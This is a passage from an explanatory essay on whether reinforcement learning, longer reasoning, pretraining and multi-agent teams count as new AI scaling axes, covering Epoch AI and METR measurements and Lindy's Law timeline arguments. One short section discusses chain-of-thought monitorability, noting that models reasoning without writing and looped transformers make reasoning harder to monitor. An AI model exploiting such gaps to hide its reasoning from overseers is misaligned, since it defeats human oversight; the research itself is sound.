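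The split matters for costs but is less useful for working out which axis produced the gains. A model without the RL training generally can't use 30 times as many tokens productively, so most of the "longer thinking" column depends on both axes.

### Epoch AI's reply

In February 2026, Epoch AI agreed with Ord that when a model can solve a task at all, more inference often seems to improve its results more efficiently than more RL does. It doubted his estimate of how much less efficient RL is, because the chart axes had no numbers, there were few data points, and scaling trends often depend on details that outsiders can't see.

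Epoch AI also thought the slope had probably improved. OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a tiny part of the budget, and developers had since built better and more varied training tasks. In the experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the best recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO. Doubling Ord's slope from 15 to 30 points per tenfold increase in RL compute would reduce the increase needed for a 60-point gain from 10,000 times to 100 times. Those experiments used far less compute than o1 or o3, though, so they show that the algorithm can matter this much but don't establish that it did at OpenAI.

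Epoch AI also objected that the cost of inference falls quickly for any fixed level of ability. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score about 27 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That December, GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million for the same score. GPT-5.2 cost more per token, so the total cost fell by only about a factor of three in eight months, or a factor of roughly five a year. Epoch AI estimated that the cost generally falls by a factor of five to ten a year, as developers train small models to imitate large ones, teach models to reason more concisely, and buy better chips.

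At that rate, a thirtyfold increase in the cost of a query disappears in about one and a half to two years. Epoch AI warned that benchmarks may overstate how capable the small imitating models are, since they tend to be brittle, and that some abilities may need a minimum model size. The objection counters Ord's worry that the burden will last, but not his claim that each further improvement at the frontier costs much more than the one before. A user who wants the best available model now still has to pay for its long chains of thought.

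### A curve with a ceiling

Outsiders lacked this data for OpenAI's models, but it is available for smaller ones. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 processor-hours for RL experiments, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model. They compared design choices in runs of up to 16,000 processor-hours, then applied the best ones in the 100,000-processor-hour run that tested their S-shaped law.

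Under that law, going from 10 to 90 percent of the total gain takes 81^(1/B) times as much compute, where B is the steepness of the curve. With the final recipe, B was about 2.0, so the factor is about nine. With an older formula for turning rewards into updates, B was 1.77 and the factor is about 12.

For a fixed model and a fixed set of problems, RL delivers most of its gain within about one tenfold increase in compute, so under those conditions it barely qualifies as a scaling axis. OpenAI's chart kept rising through four tenfold increases, perhaps because it covers two models that differ in more than compute. Whether RL lasts as a scaling axis depends on how long developers can keep raising the performance ceiling.

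Khatri and colleagues found several ways to raise the ceiling on RL performance. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute. Allowing outputs of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed learning at first but led to better final results, and larger batches of problems had a similar effect. Dropping problems from training once the model solved them at least 90 percent of the time also helped.

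Other choices mostly affected how quickly the model approached its ceiling. These included how to scale the advantages and whether to have the model write new attempts continuously during training so that fewer processors sat idle. Some methods that looked best in short runs had lower ceilings, so short runs alone were not a reliable way to choose a method.

The difference between the two kinds of choice is not always clear. When Khatri and colleagues reversed the choices in their final recipe one at a time, the ceiling hardly moved, and repeat runs of the same recipe varied by about 0.02 anyway. Higher numerical precision had raised the ceiling a lot in a weaker recipe, but it made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model in the final one, probably because it fixed an instability that the other improvements also reduced.

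### Later scaling laws for RL

In October 2026 Cheng and colleagues compared the S-shaped curve with a simpler law that several groups had adopted that year:

R(C) = R₀ + b log(C/C_ref)

Here C_ref is a reference amount of compute and b is the gain for each equal step in log compute. This is the straight line Ord drew. They argued that most RL runs are too short to reach the flat part of the S-curve.

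Both laws fitted their data almost perfectly. Predictions for mathematics stayed accurate up to about twice the compute used in the fit, while results for code and planning were noisier. A factor of two is too small to choose between the laws, which give similar predictions in the middle of the curve but entirely different ones for another hundredfold increase in compute.

In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained small networks from scratch on two video games, without a language model. They converted the scores into Elo ratings by treating each game as a match between two trained agents. Each tenfold increase in compute raised ratings by about 241 points in one video game and 224 in the other, enough for the stronger agent to win about four out of five matches. The scaling law still made good predictions at 100 times the compute.

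Average game scores were much harder to predict than Elo ratings. Elo ratings have no maximum, while pass rates can't exceed 100 percent, so the choice of measure partly explains why one trend is a straight line and the other an S. Even with Elo ratings, Zheng and colleagues argued that scaling laws need not exist for every RL environment. In one game, the best model size did not always grow with the budget. Developers can't assume that a new set of tasks will behave as predictably as mathematics did.

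### How much companies spend on RL

Companies publish very little about how much compute they use for RL, and most of it is ratios. Khatri and colleagues reported that RL compute rose more than tenfold from o1 to o3, with a similar jump from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4. Ord read a chart from Grok 4's launch in July 2025 as showing that RL now used as much compute as pretraining. He thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close behind.

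In the clearest disclosure from 2026, Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, said that its Composer 1.5 model used more compute for RL than for pretraining its base, according to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026). Cursor had increased RL twentyfold on that same base. If RL compute rose to equal pretraining compute, it started at 5 percent of pretraining compute, and the twentyfold increase less than doubled the total. Another twentyfold increase would multiply the total by 10.5.

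The ratio of RL to pretraining compute doesn't measure the absolute amount of either, and a company can match the two with modest RL compute if its base model took little compute to train. Still, two companies appear to have reached the point where scaling up RL adds substantially to total training compute, as Ord predicted would happen soon.

Ord also attributes RL's poor slope to how little information the reward provides. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, he considers tasks that take a model about a million tokens and end in success or failure. The reward provides less than one bit of information per million tokens, while in pretraining the model learns something from every token. He estimates that RL provides about a million times less information per unit of compute. Bits are a poor measure of usefulness, since many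 of those learned in pretraining concern things like spelling and formatting. But the problem gets worse as tasks get longer, and RL has the most to add on long tasks.

### When longer thinking doesn't help

Ord found that using 100 times more inference compute often raises reasoning models' scores on a benchmark from about 20 to 80 percent. He also noted exceptions where scores rose more slowly or plateaued early.

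*Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025) sampled many solutions to each problem from three open models, R1, QwQ and LIMO, and grouped them by length. Longer solutions were not consistently more accurate, and on hard problems they were sometimes less accurate. For all three models, correct solutions were shorter on average than wrong ones.

This doesn't mean that the extra thinking caused the mistakes, because a model that finds a good approach early can stop, while one that hasn't found one keeps writing. To measure the effect of thinking time, an experimenter has to vary it.

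*Towards Thinking-Optimal Scaling of Test-Time Compute for LLM Reasoning* (2025) trained models to reason at different levels of effort, using 1,300 problems that each had a short, a medium and a long solution. Low effort worked best on the school math problems of GSM8K, so longer thinking can hurt performance, at least on easy questions. More effort helped on harder problems.

Simply forcing a model to continue works less well. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) studied a method that adds the word "Wait" whenever the model is about to stop. Doing this repeatedly gave inconsistent results. But cutting the model off early reliably produced a rising curve, because accuracy recovers as the limit is relaxed. Such a curve can look like successful scaling even if the model never does better than it would without a limit.

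Inference-time compute is therefore a real scaling axis for hard problems, but a developer can't extend it very far just by making a given model write more. More RL can teach the model to use longer chains of thought. Developers can also run parallel attempts, though scores may rise much more slowly with compute. In the o3 preview's ARC test, each tenfold increase in attempts added only about five points.

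### Pretraining resumes

Ord wrote in 2025 that pretraining had stalled and that companies may have lost an effective way to turn compute into intelligence. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published data on this in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). It reports the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models on a fixed set of the company's own code that OpenAI had kept out of training.

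The measure is log-perplexity, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next (Raschka, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, 2026). GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model about 0.76, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). These scores mean that GPT-4 gave the correct next token a probability of about 40 percent on average (geometric mean), and the recent model about 47 percent.

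Most of the improvement is recent. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these pretraining losses in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, leaving out an internal OpenAI model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

Raschka takes the data as evidence that pretraining never plateaued. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Both can be right. The much larger GPT-4.5 had a loss similar to that of GPT-5.5 in 2026, so more pretraining did help when OpenAI tried it, but the company's main products didn't use a model that large. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on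 the same base model, GPT-4o, and relied on RL and other later training for 18 months until it fixed its problems with pretraining.

OpenAI's models improved greatly at mathematics and programming while their ability to predict text barely changed, which is some of the best evidence for the newer axes, RL and inference-time compute. Log-perplexity couldn't have shown those gains, because it is measured on the base model, before RL and without a chain of thought.

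The jump in 2026 is less certain than it looks. Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer puts more text into each token, each token is harder to predict, which could hide some progress before 2026.

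The chart also plots loss against dates instead of compute, so it can't show how steeply loss falls as pretraining compute increases. The loss may have fallen because OpenAI used much more compute, because it found better methods, or both. Raschka would like to see the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would settle much of this argument.

### How the axes affect each other

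Pachocki thinks other methods are mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that pretraining creates. Experiments support some dependence on pretraining. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* used chess as a small-scale test, pretraining models on human games and then applying RL. When models had many attempts per problem, longer pretraining kept improving the results. The larger model in Khatri and colleagues' experiments also gained more from each unit of RL.

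Pretraining can also replace some inference. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) studied how well OpenAI's models reason without writing anything down. Models whose base model had a lower loss did better, and some changes to the network design also helped. A model that can do more of a calculation before it writes a token needs fewer tokens, so better pretraining can reduce inference compute.

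draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link and mentions a report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a network that sends each token through the same layers several times. Looping deepens the calculation without a longer chain of thought. If developers adopt it widely, counting tokens will no longer be a good way to measure inference-time compute.

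These interactions make it hard to estimate a separate slope for any axis. Ord's comparison of o1 and o3 works fairly well if both were built on the same base model. Outsiders can't repeat it for the models of 2026, because pretraining, RL and perhaps the network design all changed together.

### Adding more agents

A developer can also spend inference-time compute on more agents that work on a task together.

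The main obstacle to scaling by adding agents is that copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. In a simple statistical model where any two agents' errors have a correlation of ρ, N agents provide as much evidence as N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. If ρ is 0.2, ten agents are equivalent to about 3.6 independent ones, and no number of agents is equivalent to more than five. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a scaling law with a parameter β that developers can estimate from a small trial. If β is near zero, the team has a hard ceiling of this kind, and if it is positive, extra agents still add independent evidence.

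Adding agents can also make a team less accurate or less efficient. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested teams on academic questions. With models of about 70 billion parameters, accuracy on reasoning tasks rose to a peak and then fell sharply as the team grew, while accuracy on knowledge tests suffered less. Teams of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters consistently failed to benefit from more agents. In web development, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that the first few extra agents reduced the number of tokens each one used. Beyond an efficient range, coordination took up more of the effort and the total cost kept rising.

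Better coordination can delay the decline. Programming agents usually work on separate copies of the code, and their changes conflict when combined. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) resolved each conflict as it arose, while the agent still had its reasoning available. As the maximum team size grew from two to eight agents, the number of software projects completed rose from 7 to 10 out of 16, at a steady cost of $5 to $6 per percentage point. However, the average team grew only about threefold, from 2.0 to 6.4 agents.

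The widest range comes from *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026), whose system kept improving up to 128 agents while the alternatives leveled off or got worse. The system limits how much of the others' work each agent reads and gives no agent a fixed job, so a broken agent does little harm. That range would be wide enough for a scaling axis if the gains held up on other tasks. But the agents ran on a 9-billion-parameter model, and a team of seven scored only 19.4 percent, so there was a lot of room for improvement. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) tested 260 combinations of models, tasks and team designs with compute held constant, and found that coordination helped less once a single agent was already good at the task.

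## Whether progress sped up when the new axes opened

A steady trend in AI progress wouldn't rule out that RL and longer thinking opened a new paradigm in 2024, even though a new paradigm might be expected to speed progress up. Suppose pretraining adds 8 points a year to some measure of capability, then gets harder to scale and adds only 3. If RL starts adding 5 points a year at the same time, the total stays at 8, although most of the progress now comes from RL.

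Faster progress could also be wrongly credited to the new axes, since a company could cause it just by spending more on pretraining. Judging their effect requires estimating what would have happened without them, which is harder than checking whether overall progress sped up.

A one-time gain would raise the trend line for AI progress without changing its slope, while an axis that developers keep scaling should make the line steeper, at least until RL uses as much compute as pretraining.

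### The compute-equivalent gain from reasoning

About a year after o1's announcement, Epoch AI estimated how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. It fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, to the training compute and benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models, found the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score, and divided that by GPT-4o's compute. On GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, it estimated that GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much compute.

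Epoch AI did the same for two mathematics benchmarks and for other pairs of models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The estimated gains ranged from 1 to 100, with a central figure of about 10. For comparison, Epoch AI thought the reasoning models had probably used less than 20 percent more training compute than their counterparts. It thought the gain was plausibly larger than the gain from transformers or mixture-of-experts models, at least on these benchmarks.

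The range is wide partly because scores follow a sigmoid as compute grows. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute triples the odds of a right answer. A model that scores 50 percent then needs 10 times the compute to reach 75 percent, 100 times for 90 percent, and 1,000 times for 96 percent. Near the top of the curve, a six-point difference in score therefore changes the estimate by a factor of ten.

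Epoch AI also tried to separate the effects of training and thinking time by comparing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can run with extended thinking on or off. It attributed the gain from 3.5 to 3.7 with extended thinking off to training, and the further gain from turning it on to thinking time. The two contributed about equally, so each would account for a factor of about 3.2 in a tenfold gain. Ord compared the same two models and attributed most of the improvement in scores to longer thinking. They disagree partly because 3.7 produces more text than 3.5 even with extended thinking off. Ord adjusted for the extra text, while Epoch AI counted its benefit as part of the gain from training.

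Epoch AI called several parts of its method "quite suspicious". The gain depends on how long the reasoning model thinks, so there is no single correct figure. The newer GPT models also had better pretraining methods, but the fit attributes all of their improvement to compute, which makes the curve too steep and probably makes the estimated gain too low. There were few data points, some test questions may have leaked into training data, and outsiders had to guess which model was built on which. Very large gains are also partly hypothetical, because there isn't enough text for a pretraining run many orders of magnitude bigger.

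Reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about 10 percent of the benchmarks and more than five percentage points on most of the rest. It helped little with guessing where a photo was taken or writing fiction. Epoch AI warned that benchmarks may make the gain look broader than it is, because they tend to have answers that are easy to check, and reasoning models do best on such tasks.

Under Amodei's categories, a single tenfold gain would be one of the biggest shifts of the old curve, not a new paradigm. Finding out whether the gain kept growing as developers added more RL requires comparing several generations of models, not only o1 and GPT-4o.

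### A jump and a steeper slope

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, so readers can compare models that were tested on different benchmarks. The scale is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the best score available at each date from December 2021 to December 2025. In the best fit, the rate of improvement rises from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year on April 8, 2024. The 90 percent interval for the speed-up is wide, at 1.3 to 3.1 times, because only 17 models set a record in those four years. Epoch AI didn't compare the two lines with a smooth exponential curve, so the change may have been more gradual than in the two-line fit.

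The 90 percent interval for the bend runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and OpenAI released o1-preview on September 12, 2024. If these dates are taken at face value, progress sped up before there were any reasoning models to cause it.

But two connected lines can't represent a sudden jump, so the fit has to get steeper before the jump happens. Using data from September 2026, Epoch AI later fitted separate lines to record-setting reasoning and non-reasoning models. The index rose by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning models. When o1-preview came out, the reasoning line was already about 4.7 points higher. Going back in time, this gap closes by nearly 8 points a year, so the lines cross in early February 2024. A connected fit could therefore put the bend months before o1-preview, even if nothing changed until its release.

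Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested how well eight kinds of curve predicted later models' performance on four measures of progress. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best overall on three of them: the index, a combined mathematics score, and the length of tasks AI can complete. Reasoning models showed a one-time jump and then a slope two to three times as steep. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the exact growth rate is uncertain.

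On the fourth measure, WeirdML, a single straight line fitted best. WeirdML gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setup that companies haven't focused on in RL. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a bend would be hard to detect.

One would expect a new scaling axis to produce a jump followed by a steeper slope. But Epoch AI counts every model after February 2025 as a reasoning model, so its split between reasoning and other models is nearly a split by date. Any other lasting source of faster progress that began in late 2024 would produce the same two lines.

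### The length of tasks AI can complete

METR measures progress by how long tasks take people. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, put together 170 tasks, from one-second questions to projects of many hours, and timed skilled professionals on most of them. They then modelled an AI agent's chance of success as

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, β sets how quickly success falls on longer tasks, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half, so h is the agent's 50 percent time horizon. This horizon measures task difficulty by the time a person needs, not by how long the AI works.

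GPT-2's horizon was 2 seconds and o3's was about 110 minutes. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95 percent interval of 166 to 240 days. The trend was steady across several changes of method, from plain next-token predictors to reasoning agents with tools. But o3 was well above the trend line (p = 0.006), which suggested faster growth since 2024. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in this faster growth because the estimate was based on seven models.

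In January 2026 METR (2026) published new estimates with 228 tasks, including twice as many that take people eight hours or more.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

Growth is faster in the later periods on both sets of tasks. But changing the tasks shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, even though the models were mostly the same, so a difference of that size between two estimates may come entirely from the choice of tasks.

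A subtler problem, reported in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), is that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

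On METR's new tasks, GPT-4's horizon was about 3.5 minutes, and by early 2025 the best models had passed 30 minutes. AI crossed the easy stretch at about the time reasoning models arrived, so some of the apparent speed-up probably comes from the measure. The measure can't explain all of it, because the horizon also rose quickly above the easy stretch, from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November. That is a doubling about every 113 days, though the figure is rough because individual horizons have wide error bars.

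Errors in the human completion times matter less for the trend than for individual time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for failed attempts and for tasks that few people had tried. Some horizons changed a lot, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent.

By May 2026 the best models were outgrowing the tasks, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. On November 20, 2026, METR published a revision with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. This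 doubling time, about 110 days, falls between January's figures for the periods since 2023 and since 2024. Growth has stayed much faster than the original seven-month doubling, but these figures show no clear sign of another speed-up.

### Separating the causes

Epoch AI points out that heavier RL, more inference-time compute and written reasoning all came within a few months of each other. As reasoning models arrived, companies were also collecting better data, building tools for agents and spending more. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and that much of that money can go into compute.

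To separate these causes, a developer could take base models from 2023, 2024 and 2025, train each one with the RL methods and tasks of each year, and test every combination with the same tools and thinking time. If the newest RL made even the oldest base model nearly as good as the latest product, most of the improvement would be due to RL. If it helped only the newest base model, much more of the improvement would be due to pretraining. No company appears to have published an experiment like this with frontier models, and outsiders don't have the base models to run it.

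DeepSeek's V3 and R1 provide a small piece of evidence because they share a base model. R1 scores 139.7 on Epoch AI's index and V3 scores 133.1, a gap equal to about a year of progress at the non-reasoning rate. The real effect may be larger, since V3 had already learned partly from an earlier DeepSeek reasoning model. On METR's original tasks, however, R1's time horizon was 27 minutes and V3's was 18, a gap equal to only about four months of progress at the original doubling rate. DeepSeek had done little RL on software engineering and none with tools, so these results suggest that reasoning alone improved performance less on agentic tasks than on exam questions.

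OpenAI's models kept improving after the first jump. GPT-4o scores about 129 on the index, o1 143, o3 147 and GPT-5 150. From o1 to GPT-5, OpenAI gained 7.3 points in under eight months, or 11.5 a year, nearly twice the rate for non-reasoning models. If SemiAnalysis is right that all four share a base model, better pretraining can't explain that gain, which is probably the best public evidence that RL gave more than a one-time boost. However, Epoch AI thinks o3 may have had a newer base model, and OpenAI was presumably also improving its RL data and tools.

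The kinds of mistakes changed too. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed attempts by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1. GPT-4 had kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of them, and o1 in only 2. That is roughly what one would expect from training that rewards models for noticing errors and trying something else. (o1 gave up too early twice as often, but it was failing at harder tasks.)

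A bigger budget or a better base model should help with nearly every task, while RL should help most where a computer can check the answer. The speed-up is clearest in mathematics and programming, and weak or missing in fiction, photo location and WeirdML. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, November 2026) reported that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This pattern points to RL as the cause more than to spending in general, but it doesn't separate the effect of RL from that of data, because companies also put much of their data collection into mathematics and code.

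### AI-assisted research

By 2026, AI that helps to build better AI was another possible cause of faster progress. After investigating this at Anthropic for eleven weeks, METR staff concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. That earlier period includes the first reasoning models, so this speed-up would come on top of the one in 2024.

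Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, but thought other factors had contributed to its start in late 2025. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the explanation.

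METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct attempt yet to divide up the credit, but outsiders can't check it. The report discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Epoch AI's public scores show a similar speed-up at Anthropic. Its best model gained about 13 points a year from February 2024 to September 2025, and about 22 a year from then until June 2026. Some of this was catching up with OpenAI, whose best model was about 3 points ahead of Anthropic's in October 2025 but slightly behind by June 2026. The record across all companies kept rising at a steady 14 points a year.

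That straight line is surprising, because OpenAI's pretraining loss had started falling about seven times as fast in February 2026. If RL was still adding as much as before, better pretraining and AI-assisted research should have made the line steeper. The gains from RL may have been shrinking, as Ord predicted, while other sources of progress made up the difference. Or the new base models may not have affected the scores yet, since the data ends before GPT-6 Astra. The index can't be used to distinguish between these explanations, because it measures only total progress.

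## What the classification changes in arguments about timelines and risk

Outsiders can't tell how much of AI's recent progress came from each axis, so forecasters have a lot of freedom in how they classify reasoning models. This lets people with opposing views both count o1 as evidence for what they already believed. Those who said current methods would never reach general AI can treat reasoning models as the new idea they said was needed, while those who said current methods would be enough can treat reasoning models as part of those methods.

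### How a label can protect a forecast

In 2022 Marcus answered the question in his title *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* with "Probably so." In April 2026, after the source code of Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code leaked, he wrote in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* that "the paradigm has changed." His evidence was a 3,167-line file that matches patterns using ordinary if-then rules, with 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting. He concluded that Claude Code was neurosymbolic, and that this, rather than scaling, made it better.

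Hand-written rules around a model are too common to support that conclusion. A commenter on the essay pointed out that OpenAI had used simple string matching to screen GPT-3's output. If a few rules are enough to make a system neurosymbolic, the systems Marcus was criticizing in 2022 probably qualified too. Researchers could still test his claim about what caused the improvement by putting an older model inside the same software. If the older model did nearly as well as the newest one, he would be right. The ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that both the software and the model matter.

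The opposite move is to count new methods as part of the old paradigm, as Amodei had done with RL by 2026. This makes "the existing paradigm is enough" a weaker claim than it was in 2023, because the paradigm now includes more. If someone went on to add continual learning and every later method, the claim could never be proved wrong.

People can read the same passage in opposite ways. Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) argues that inference scaling is a new paradigm and disagrees with company executives who call it a continuation. As an example of the continuation view, Ord cites the passage in Amodei's January 2025 essay that described RL as a paradigm shift.

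To avoid this, the two sides have to agree in advance on what counts as current methods, what an AI must do, and by when. They might agree that current methods include next-token prediction, RL and chains of thought of any length, but not changes to a model's parameters after its release. The test could be whether an AI can do an ordinary office job at an unfamiliar company for six months, with a deadline at the end of 2031. If a model with fixed parameters passes, the skeptic was wrong. If only a model that keeps updating its parameters passes, the skeptic was right that current methods lacked something. If no model passes, whoever expected current methods to be enough by then was wrong.

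They would also have to classify borderline cases, such as looped transformers, before anyone knew how well those worked. Christiano wrote down his criterion eight years before o1, so he could not have fitted it to the result. Some commenters accused Chollet of doing that after o3.

### Alexander's argument about new paradigms

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, disputes the common assumption that AGI must be far away if it needs a new paradigm. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026), he asks how new the paradigm would have to be, and compares the history of AI to an evolutionary tree. LeCun thinks AGI may still use deep learning but not language models, so in his view AGI and language models would share an ancestor from around 2010. Alexander expects AGI to use neural networks in any case, because the brain is one.

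He then estimates the wait with Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that things which have lasted a long time tend to last longer. In the version he uses, if the current paradigm is a years old, the chance of waiting more than another t years for a successor is

P(wait > t) = a / (a + t)

The transformer dates from 2017, so a is 9. After three years, the formula gives a 9/12, or 75 percent, chance that its successor hasn't arrived, and so a 25 percent chance that it has. For an advance as big as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, a is 16, and the chance reaches 25 percent after a little over five years. He points out that people who think language models are enough to reach AGI expect it to take about three to five years.

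The formula also gives a 25 percent chance of waiting more than 27 years for something as big as the transformer, and more than 48 years for something as big as deep learning. Alexander mentions the heavy tail but doesn't give these figures. His calculation is a good reply to someone who is sure that AGI is decades away, but it still leaves a substantial chance that it is. This fits Ord's advice in *Broad Timelines* to have a very broad distribution rather than short or long timelines.

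The next paradigm also might not be enough for AGI. If there were an even chance that it would be, the 25 percent would fall to 12.5 percent, ignoring the small chance of a second new paradigm within the same three years. Developing a new paradigm takes time too. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but Alexander thinks most of that time went into scaling up, which companies have now done. He is probably right about methods that build on existing models, since DeepSeek trained R1-Zero in about eight days. A method that can't start from a language model, which is what Sutton seems to want, would need much more new work.

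### Which paradigm to count from

Alexander's list of landmark discoveries doesn't end with the transformer. It continues with RL from human feedback in 2022, and with chain of thought and test-time compute in 2024. The formula gives very different answers depending on which landmark is used:

| Landmark | Age in 2026 (years) | 25% chance of a successor within | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, test-time compute (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
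| RL from human feedback (2022) | 4 | 16 months | 4 years | 12 years |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

Someone who thinks reasoning models were a new paradigm, and that AGI needs one more advance of that size, should expect AGI within about two years. Those who consider reasoning models a detail have to count from an earlier landmark and expect a longer wait. Alexander sensibly matches the landmark to the size of the advance that each critic thinks is missing. But critics and supporters disagree about the size of that advance, so his method can't settle their argument.

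The list is also short, and Alexander chose it with hindsight. In 1976, nine years after the multi-layer perceptron, the formula would have given a 25 percent chance of a successor by 1979. The successor, modern deep learning, didn't arrive until 2010, and the formula would have given a 21 percent chance of a wait at least that long. In 2016 it would have given a 14 percent chance that something as important as the transformer would arrive within a year. Neither result is surprising enough to count against the formula, but two cases are too few to confirm it.

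### Whether the rule applies

Ord's *The Lindy Effect* (2023) shows that the formula follows from an argument by the astrophysicist Richard Gott, which starts from complete ignorance about how long something will last. Ord adds that the argument depends on "knowing exactly nothing" else about the thing, and that any further information generally changes the result.

Gott tested his rule on the 44 plays that were running on and off Broadway on the day he published it. By 2016, 42 had closed, all within the ranges he had predicted with 95 percent confidence. But the ranges were very wide, with each play's remaining run put between a thirty-ninth of its current age and 39 times that age.

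The physicist Carlton Caves objected that the rule fails whenever something has a known time scale. As he recounts in *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), he offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of six dogs more than ten years old, at odds of 2 to 1, that it wouldn't live to twice its age. Gott's rule gave each dog an even chance of doing so, but Gott declined the bet. By 2008 all six dogs had died. Caves thinks the rule is the best bet only when nobody can identify any time scales, and that time scales are easy to find for most human institutions and creations.

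AI research has several characteristic timescales. A training run takes months, and a large data center takes years to build. The number of researchers is also growing quickly, so calendar years may not be the right unit. Suppose research effort grows by 30 percent a year and discoveries depend on total effort. A third of all the effort since 2017 would then take only about one more year, so Lindy's Law would give a 25 percent chance of a successor within one year instead of three. If each discovery takes more effort than the last, the wait would be longer. Alexander considers both effects and expects progress to be faster than Lindy's Law predicts. He may be right, but his forecast then depends on his view of the research rather than on Lindy's Law.

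He had defended the rule a little earlier in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), as a default for people who treat AI as a black box. There he applied it to the trend in AI progress and got a 22 percent chance that the trend would last less than another two years. The rule is a reasonable default, and it gives anyone who is confident that a new paradigm is 30 years away some reason to explain why. But it is much too fragile to justify relying on the figure of 25 percent in three years.

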